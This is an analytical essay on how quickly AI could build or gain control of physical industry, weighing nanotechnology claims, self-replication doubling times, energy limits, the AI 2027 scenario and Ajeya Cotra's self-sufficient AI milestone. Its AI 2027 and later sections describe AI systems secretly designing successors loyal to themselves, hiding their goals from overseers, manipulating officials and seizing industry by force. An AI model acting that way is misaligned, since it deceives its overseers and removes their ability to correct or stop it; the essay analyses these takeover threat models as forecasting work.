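*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, by the computational physicist who writes as titotal, replies that three frames are consistent with infinitely many laws. Over such a short fall, nobody could tell Einstein's theory from Newton's, or even from a rule that gravity is the same everywhere. titotal also presents simulated images of an apple and some grass that involve neither theory. Choosing between possible laws takes experiments designed to tell them apart. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that a superintelligence would compare vastly more hypotheses than a person and favour the simplest. One defender thinks the basic laws would fit in less than a kilobyte, so a few megabytes of images could be enough to find them. Another agrees that an AI could learn a lot from little data but declines to defend the claim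 about three frames.

titotal is right about the three frames, but this matters little for nanotechnology. An AI would start with all of published physics, which already includes the laws that govern atoms. The difficulty is working out what those laws imply. An exact calculation for *n* electrons that can each be in one of two states involves 2^*n* numbers. For 300 electrons, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, and good ones can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer. A better AI would surely find better approximations, but it would still have to check them against real molecules.

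Protein folding supports both sides. Yudkowsky later said that people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't solve it. He also said he had considered it the hardest or least likely step in his scenario. AlphaFold, which is far from superintelligent, has since solved much of it. But there is no dataset of diamond-building reactions comparable to the one AlphaFold learned from, and researchers can't fully predict what a protein will do from its shape.

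### What happened when people tried

Some researchers have tried to build Drexler's machines. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to have many devices assembling complex structures in parallel by 2023 and nanofactories on sale by 2030. Almost everyone in the project worked on theory.

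In one of the project's papers, a simulated tool carries two carbon atoms to a diamond surface and is meant to leave them there. Atoms are too small to grip by friction, so the tool has to form a chemical bond with its load. titotal compares this to laying a brick after gluing your hand to it. The carbon attached easily to the diamond, but the better of two tools failed to release it in four out of five simulations. Two tools that touched could also fuse and become useless. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported success every time, but titotal finds this hard to believe.

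Moriarty's group in Nottingham was the only one to attempt experiments, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. The surface was so hard to image that the researchers couldn't have told whether they had placed an atom correctly. They moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. A good AI might have recommended silicon from the start and saved most of the ten months. But if the machines had to be made of diamond, someone would still have had to invent a better way to image its surface.

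titotal guesses that the technology is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all. In 2015 Drexler and the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a decade might be enough, given plenty of money and an agreed plan. A tenfold speedup, like the one Amodei predicts for biology, would shorten these estimates to six years and one year. Shortening them to six weeks and one week would take the 520-fold speedup that a century of progress in ten weeks requires.

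titotal expects delivery times, sample preparation and broken equipment to slow an AI down too, but explicitly leaves out an intelligence explosion. One reader replied that an AI could simply wait weeks or months for its simulations to finish. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI could never develop the technology, but it concedes that the work would take longer than a week. Epoch AI asks how much sooner an army of AIs could deliver nanotechnology, but nobody seems to have published a detailed estimate.

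### Placing atoms and designing proteins

Placing individual atoms is currently accurate but extremely slow. In 1990 IBM researchers reported spelling out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which took 22 hours. By 2004 Australian scientists could put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. In 2016 a group in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by moving more than 8,000 gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms. Silicon Quantum Computing reported in 2025 that it had built an 11-qubit quantum processor from phosphorus atoms in silicon. Each of these devices is a flat pattern or a few atoms inside an ordinary crystal, and none can make anything.

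*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) says the technology is still at an early stage and mostly confined to specialised fields. According to Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing*, Drexler said in 2022 that researchers were still "building tools that will enable us to build tools".

Chemists have also made molecules that act as machines, and three chemists shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2016. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and puts it down elsewhere. Changes in the acidity of the surrounding liquid drive the arm. "Nanocars" with wheels made of carbon molecules have reached 300 nanometres an hour, which means they would take about eight years to cross the width of a finger.

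Protein design has advanced much faster. David Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins on computers, and researchers now use AI to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, form cages or speed up simple reactions. A computer can produce a design within minutes, and cells can then make trillions of copies. Testing takes days or weeks, and many designs fail. The ribosomes that make these proteins link 20 amino acids a second, 50,000 times slower than the million operations a second described in *Nanosystems*. Progress in protein design makes the first stage of Yudkowsky's scenario much more believable than it was in 2008, but it does much less to support the later stages, which require machines made of other materials.

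The number of failed attempts would largely determine how long the route takes. Suppose it has four stages and each round of designing, making and testing lasts a week. If every design worked the first time, the machines would be ready in four weeks. If each stage needed six rounds, about the number of recipes the A-Lab tried per compound, they would take 24 weeks. An AI could test thousands of designs at once to reduce the number of rounds, but it couldn't test the second stage before the first one worked. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how many stages there would be.

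### Bacteria, fruit flies and rats

Once a machine could copy itself, the remaining time would depend on how fast it did so. Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast that could be. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. The table applies these doubling times to a machine that starts with the mass of a single bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram. The total mass would reach a tonne after 60 doublings and a billion tonnes, roughly half the world's yearly steel production, after another 30.

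| Doubling time | Comparison | One machine to a tonne | One machine to a billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Fast-growing bacteria and algae | 5 days | 7.5 days |
| 2.8 hours | *Nanosystems* | 7 days | 10 days |
| 3 days | Fruit flies | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6 weeks | Rats | 7 years | 10 years |

Only the first two rows fit a scenario that takes weeks. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything as simple as a bacterium could build complex machines. They include fruit flies because a fly has a brain and can act on what it senses, and rats because flies may be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy.

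All three comparisons leave out most of the supply chain. Laboratory bacteria usually live on sugar and other prepared nutrients, fruit flies on yeast and fruit, and rats on grain. All of these diets depend on plants, which slowly turn air and sunlight into food. A rat population can double in six weeks only if a farm has spent a season growing the rats' food, and the farm doesn't double along with the rats. Algae make their own food from sunlight, and the fastest still double every couple of hours. But as Binder points out in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, algae can't generate electricity, move energy over long distances or hold up a large structure.

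None of these organisms makes steel or chips either. Some bacteria grow tiny crystals of magnetite, an iron oxide, but none smelts iron, which melts at 1,538 °C. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that machines could copy themselves like insects and then, on a signal, switch to building something more complex. Drug companies already do something similar when they grow bacteria and then have them produce insulin. That works because insulin is a protein, and ribosomes make proteins.

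Supporters of nanotechnology can answer that nobody would need steel or silicon, because diamond-like materials would be stronger and molecular computers faster. They may be right, but no organism makes such materials or computers, so biological doubling times are poor evidence of how fast machines that make them could multiply. Fruit flies show that a complicated object can copy itself within days if it is made of soft materials and supplied with food. Machines that make hard materials from air or rock could be faster or slower.

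An organism can be dangerous without being able to make chips. So an AI that needs an industry isn't helped by another possible reply, that it wouldn't need diamond because engineered organisms could do enough harm by themselves.

### The limit set by sunlight

Energy sets a firmer limit than biology does. In a brief discussion of nanotechnology at the end of his essay on solar power, Binder argues that tiny machines that stored energy overnight and sent it across a country would still need batteries and cables. These take about the same energy to make whether factories or tiny machines build them, so the system would double in weeks, like his system without nanotechnology. Only machines that did all their work where the sunlight fell could double much faster, and for these he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

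A simple calculation shows what hours would require. Getting a kilogram of carbon out of carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules. On Binder's figures for a sunny site, a square metre of solar film delivers about 40 watts on average. If the machines consist of carbon and waste no energy, then

minimum doubling time = 0.69 × *m* × 33,000,000 / 40

*m* is the mass of machinery on each square metre, in kilograms, and the answer is in seconds. Machines weighing a kilogram per square metre need at least 6.6 days to double, and machines weighing 100 grams, the same as Binder's film, need at least 16 hours. To match the 2.8 hours in *Nanosystems*, they could weigh no more than about 17 grams per square metre, a fifth as much as office paper. That layer would have to collect light, capture carbon dioxide, compute and build copies of itself.

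A billion tonnes of such a film would cover about 59 million square kilometres, or two fifths of the world's land. Machines fed with natural gas could be thicker and more compact, but they would depend on wells and pipelines, and on whoever controls those.

Working locally also makes it harder to keep doubling. If the machines never move anything, only those at the edge of a patch have room for new copies. The patch then spreads at a steady speed, like mould on bread, and its area grows with the square of time instead of doubling at regular intervals. To keep doubling, the machines would have to scatter copies of themselves over long distances, and each copy would have to land somewhere with sunlight and room to grow.

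## Control of factories, mines and power: AI 2027 and self-sufficient AI

Tiny machines that used sunlight to build copies of themselves from air might be able to multiply without anyone's permission. Every other route to rapid growth depends on mines, factories and power stations that people own and can switch off. An AI could design everything those plants make without controlling any of them. It could also direct daily production while the owners remained free to replace it. It would control the plants in the strong sense only if the owners could not take them back.

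AI already designs equipment, including parts of fusion experiments, and it has begun to direct production on a small scale. Slashdot describes a washing-machine factory in Jingzhou, China, where the appliance maker Midea uses an AI "factory brain". Its 14 software agents coordinate the robots and machines. This is good evidence that AI can direct a factory engineers have carefully arranged for it, but no evidence that AI could keep control of the factory against Midea's wishes.

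### Who hands over industry in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known story of how AI might go from designing things to controlling industry. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In October, a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI that may be working against them. In the "race" ending, they vote 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. In the "slowdown" ending, they stop using Agent-4 and build AI systems that do what the committee wants.

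People willingly hand over industry to AI in both endings of AI 2027. In the race ending, OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy in November 2027 because it promises better power plants, profitable products and victory over China, which is only months behind. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always follow its advice. It then convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing.

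Both governments respond by creating special economic zones, where they waive the usual regulations and an AI plans production. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 uses their phones and augmented-reality glasses to tell them how to build each factory.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the US president decides in February 2028 to try to defeat China instead of making a deal. The special economic zones follow, and OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts buying car factories.

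| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| February 2028 | No zones yet | Both countries announce zones; a tenth of US car plants could make 100,000 robots a month |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 starts to transform the economy | Forecast output of a million robots a month |
| End of 2028 | A million robots a month | Rapid growth, but no figure |
| 2029 | Zones spread around the world, and by late in the year people realise they are obsolete | Robots and fusion power are common; people see that AI will do almost all work within a few years |
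| 2030 | The AI kills almost everyone | People live well under a world government that the United States controls |

The million robots include vehicles and factory equipment as well as humanoids.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people lose control almost two years before they become obsolete. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which they had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 could attempt a coup then, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it works through politics instead. It still depends on human workers, but its position is secure because nobody with the authority to stop it wants to. If this is plausible, forecasts of robot production can't show when people would lose control.

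But the race ending requires Agent-5 to hide its goals from OpenBrain's staff, the US government and the army for more than two years, while China's AI does the same. The 6–4 vote also suggests that Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't consider the outcome inevitable.

### The assumptions behind a million robots a month

The industrial part of the story makes several assumptions about speed:

- AI develops the new robots largely in simulation, with far fewer real-world tests than human engineers would need.
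- Factories switch to making robots about five times as fast as American industry switched to making weapons in the Second World War, because AI directs every worker and tracks every delivery.
- A robot economy that supplied all its own needs would double in about a year. It doubles faster at first because it can buy materials and equipment from the human economy.
- When it outgrows those supplies, AI finds new mines and better ways to process ore.

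To support the yearly doubling, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare a car factory with its output. Tesla's Shanghai plant can make 750,000 cars a year, which weigh about 1.5 million tons. If the plant weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 600,000 tons and makes its own weight in cars in under five months. But the comparison leaves out the other plants that supply its steel, glass and batteries. Binder's input-output tables include the suppliers and still give a doubling time of about a year, so the assumption is reasonable even though this argument for it is weak.

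Growth in the scenario speeds up about 32-fold (1.5 orders of magnitude) over a few years. An economy that started out doubling every 20 years would then double in under eight months. This is at the slow end of Binder's estimate of four to eight months for an economy that has chosen its methods afresh. However, Binder's simulated economy takes about four years to double for the first time, whereas people in the race ending become obsolete about a year and a half after the zones open.

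The factory conversions are also very fast. At five times the wartime speed, General Motors would have flown its first copied fighter in six weeks, and Ford would have brought its bomber plant to full speed in seven months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they would have forecast much faster growth if they had fully believed this claim.

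Actual production is far behind. Manufacturers shipped roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, or about 5,300 a month. To reach a million a month by the end of 2028, output would have to double about every three and a half months. It has recently doubled about every six months, which would bring it to a million a month in 2030.

A shortage of parts could cause further delay. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that most components don't limit production, but the supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, supports only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Building a million a month would take about 24 times as many reducers. The gap would be smaller if most of the new robots were vehicles and fixed machines, but gearbox makers would still have to expand greatly before the robots could help them.

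### Revised dates and a slower plan

AI 2027 comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that regularly checks its forecasts. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A later update from the group raised this to 70–90%. If the whole scenario ran at 75% of its original pace, robot production would reach a million a month in spring 2030 instead of late 2028, and people would become obsolete in mid-2031. But the grades mainly cover AI itself, so they are weak evidence about factories.

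Other revisions go in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The later update lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs, because its model now includes the time it takes to train a new AI with each improvement. The group also says its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any delay that governments might cause, and governments have more say over mines and power stations than over software.

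In July 2026 the AI Futures Project presented *AI 2040*, a scenario it would recommend, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, they stop for a time at AI that is about as good as top human experts, and cap computing power to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. GDP still grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest. Even this slower plan assumes an industrial explosion, in which world GDP rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months on average.

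Some readers objected to this physical build-out. One asked what would happen if investors cut spending before AI earned enough, if chips and electricity stayed scarce for years, or if robots took much longer than software to become reliable. A co-author replied that shortages do slow growth in the scenario, but not enough to prevent it. He or she added that if AI can soon do all AI research, robots able to build power stations and mines will probably follow soon after.

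A reader with long experience of industrial sites disagreed with that last step. The reader wrote that even folding sheet metal is brutally difficult to automate with machine learning, and that factories that build themselves would take years to get going under very optimistic assumptions. Language models have become much better at controlling robots this autumn, but a factory contains thousands of tasks like folding sheet metal and has to do nearly all of them reliably. The reader's comparison of SpaceX with Facebook is much weaker evidence that industry is slower than software. SpaceX is older and took far longer to go public, but going public depends on what the owners want, and SpaceX reached orbit six years after it was founded.

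### When AI could do without people

People use "AGI" to mean different things, so in January Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone intended to have only one meaning (Cotra, 2026, *Self-sufficient AI*). **Self-sufficient AI** means AI systems that, together with their chips, robots, mines and power stations, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair everything that wore out and find new materials when old sources ran low. Cotra thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

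The definition depends on what AI is doing as well as what it could do. If AI could run every power station but people still ran them, the systems might fail without those people before the necessary robots were built. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects the AI industry to put such abilities to use within a couple of years, because it is lightly regulated and eager to automate. This is easy to believe of chip design, but mines and electricity grids also serve customers outside the AI industry, and their owners and regulators may be in less of a hurry.

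Cotra chose this milestone partly because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would soon stop running. But an AI could take over without killing everyone, and she thinks it might keep control while still relying on people for important physical work.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds for any industry. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce at least some output without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. The table uses invented numbers for an industry that makes 100 units with both people and AI.

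| Threshold | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 40 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

Farming hasn't reached even the first threshold. Tractors multiply what farmers can grow, but they would stand still without farmers. Chess has passed the last threshold, because human help can only make a chess program play worse.

Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy, could reach parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Production of the chips, fabs and power stations that AI runs on would reach the same milestones later, as companies installed more AI and built more robots. Supremacy in producing AI goes well beyond self-sufficiency. By then, she expects human involvement to hinder work on any physical goal with a measurable result. Every country would depend on an automated army, and AI systems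 could easily take over the world if they tried.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee debated the original milestone in 2026. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening. His median is 50 years. Cotra kept to her forecast that it will more likely than not happen within ten years.

They disagree much less about intelligence than these numbers suggest. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years, but he expects it to lack bodies. Cotra thinks poor control is the main limit on today's humanoids, so better AI would make many existing robots useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, and he worries about repairs as much as hands, because even a clever robot won't pay for itself if it goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor.

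Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots that worked. Six years ago he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots were bringing people lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance took too much labour and that delivering lunch earned too little. Building chip factories would be extremely profitable, but maintaining the robots might still take too much labour.

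Once a good robot exists, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to make 100 million to a billion of them. That isn't especially slow, since manufacturers are making about 50,000 humanoids a year, and doubling output every year would bring it to 100 million a year in 11 years and a billion in a little over 14. Cotra accepts that the disagreement is partly about whether that growth has already begun. Lee's own range puts self-sufficiency within reach by the late 2030s if today's humanoids count as good robots, but the 10 to 20 years haven't begun if someone still has to invent a robot that lasts.

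They also disagree about the last few tasks. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with cheap, specialised machines and pay a person to do the rest. Each machine would then produce more, but people would still be necessary. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these remaining tasks at about the same time, much as language models learned to write essays, answer questions and program. She also takes seriously a second route, in which superintelligent AI invents tiny machines that do the work without needing robots. Lee thinks that might take decades.

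Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots had bad hands, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. The recent growth in shipments favours Cotra. But Lee also wants to see the robots replace a growing share of workers and become cheap to repair, and few of them work in factories or warehouses so far. Cotra would move her dates later if general-purpose robotics stagnated, which it clearly hasn't.

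### Counting the people AI still needs

Cotra suggests tracking how many people the AI industry needs to sustain itself, which she guesses is tens of millions today. The number matters because a few thousand people might help an AI, willingly or under coercion, but it is hard to imagine tens of millions doing so.

If the number is 30 million now, her forecast would require it to halve every eight months to reach 1,000 in ten years. If the industry also doubled in size every year, the labour needed for each unit of output would have to halve about every five months. General-purpose robots could make this happen suddenly near the end of the decade, but steady improvements to existing factories almost certainly couldn't.

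When Cotra asks whether millions of robots might need only a few thousand human helpers, Lee says no. People climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables and deal with whatever goes wrong in mines. These jobs are spread around the world, so a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. He thinks an AI could direct a whole society through cameras and earpieces at least ten years before robots could do everything, but that it would still need tens of millions of people.

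His objection is strong if the AI's goal is to keep the present economy running. An AI whose only goal was its own survival could do without most products and mines, use up existing stocks and grow slowly for a while. The count therefore needs to be for a specific AI population size and period. It should also separate people with rare skills from people an AI could instruct, who are much easier to replace.

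### How well AI runs a business today

AI has a mixed record with much smaller enterprises. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let staff talk it into discounts. In January 2026 Cotra wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 still couldn't manage a profitable vending machine. She blamed weak long-term memory and an inability to learn on the job.

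Those models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones. Newer models still fall short on Epoch AI's office tasks, but Axiom's agents showed that AI can organise a huge amount of work when a program checks every step. By contrast, a business has to decide whom to trust and what to do when a supplier fails, and nothing checks those decisions until the money is gone.

A better test would be to let an AI run an ordinary factory for a year and count how often people had to step in. Midea's system might do well, but a washing-machine line is much more predictable than a mine.

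### Granted, bought or seized

Competition is the most likely reason for people to give AI control, and it can lead them to do so without anyone deciding that AI should rule. A company that sets prices and orders parts at a weekly meeting can't keep up with a rival whose AI does both within seconds. If the company gives its own AI the same control, the owners keep the legal right to overrule it, but they may lose money each time they do. Governments face the same pressure when they think an enemy's army has stopped waiting for human approval.

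Cotra's parity threshold measures how much people depend on AI. In the invented example, switching off the AI at parity would destroy 70% of output. Owners could still do it, but they might not dare, even though the AI would also lose 60% without them. They would be freer to switch it off if they kept staff and equipment that could run the essential plants without it. This would cost money every year, so competition would discourage it too.

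An AI might also buy control of factories. It can't own one in its own name today, but it could advise or manage a company that owns one. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, a fraction of a percent of OpenBrain's shares is enough to buy the car plants, and their owners are happy to sell. Half a percent of a $10 trillion company would be $50 billion. An AI that bought a plant this way would control it only as long as the company's human shareholders and directors, and the courts, cooperated.

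Seizing industry by force is hard because a captured mine produces nothing if the workers leave. An AI would need robots to replace them or some way to make them stay. Force becomes more practical as industry needs fewer people and armies give AI more weapons. In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI uses force only after it already runs the factories and the armies. This order seems more plausible than an early revolt, because an AI that expects people to give it more power has little reason to fight them for it.

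### Which countries would gain

A country that automated first could quickly outgrow the rest. If its economy began at a quarter of world output and doubled every year while the others grew by 3%, it would match all the others combined in about 20 months and produce 90% of the world's output after five years. If two equal countries both doubled their output every year, the one that started a year earlier would stay twice as large as the other. If they doubled every four months, it would stay eight times as large.

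The country with the best AI might not lead. The AI Futures Project puts China's models about seven months behind America's. But China makes roughly 30% of the world's manufactured goods, and the United States about 16%. If US output doubled every year, it would take about 11 months to reach China's current level. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* reports that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than all other countries together. According to Epoch AI, a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and over two years in most Western countries. The United States could easily lose the advantage of its AI lead while waiting for construction permits.

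Other countries could try to defend themselves by refusing to sell the leader ore, chip-making machines or other goods it couldn't yet produce, though this would work for only a few years. They could also copy its technology or threaten war. Countries that expected to fall hopelessly behind would have a reason to act early, which makes the first years of an industrial explosion especially dangerous.

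Authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a race because they can clear land without long disputes and limit consumption. On Binder's figures, an economy with almost no consumption could grow nearly twice as fast as one where people consumed 40–50% of the surplus. But democracies have also waived rules and rationed goods in wartime, and both kinds of government could use AI planning in special zones. The advantage would probably be greatest at the beginning, when voters might still refuse the zones.

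The effects within countries could last longer. Rulers now depend on citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. In the slowdown ending, almost all government revenue will soon come from AI companies, and Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to a poor country with giant oil fields. A government that doesn't need its people's work has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Oil money didn't have this effect in Norway, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still needed soldiers and police who were willing to obey. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that robots under the plotters' command would have carried out.

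A small group could therefore gain power even if AI obeyed its owners perfectly. In the slowdown ending, the committee that controls the AI could return its power to elected institutions or keep it indefinitely, and Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both plausible. The outcome depends largely on whether the committee's members disagree, because a divided committee can't use the AI for one side and some members might warn Congress.

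A reader of AI Futures Project's 2026 plan thinks governments wouldn't leave the matter to private companies. If politicians came to believe that superintelligence was near and dangerous, taking over the companies would be a simple and popular promise, and American law already gives the president wide powers over industry in an emergency. A takeover would settle who owned the AI without making it obey them. It would also put the factories, the army and the means of replacing workers and soldiers under one government.
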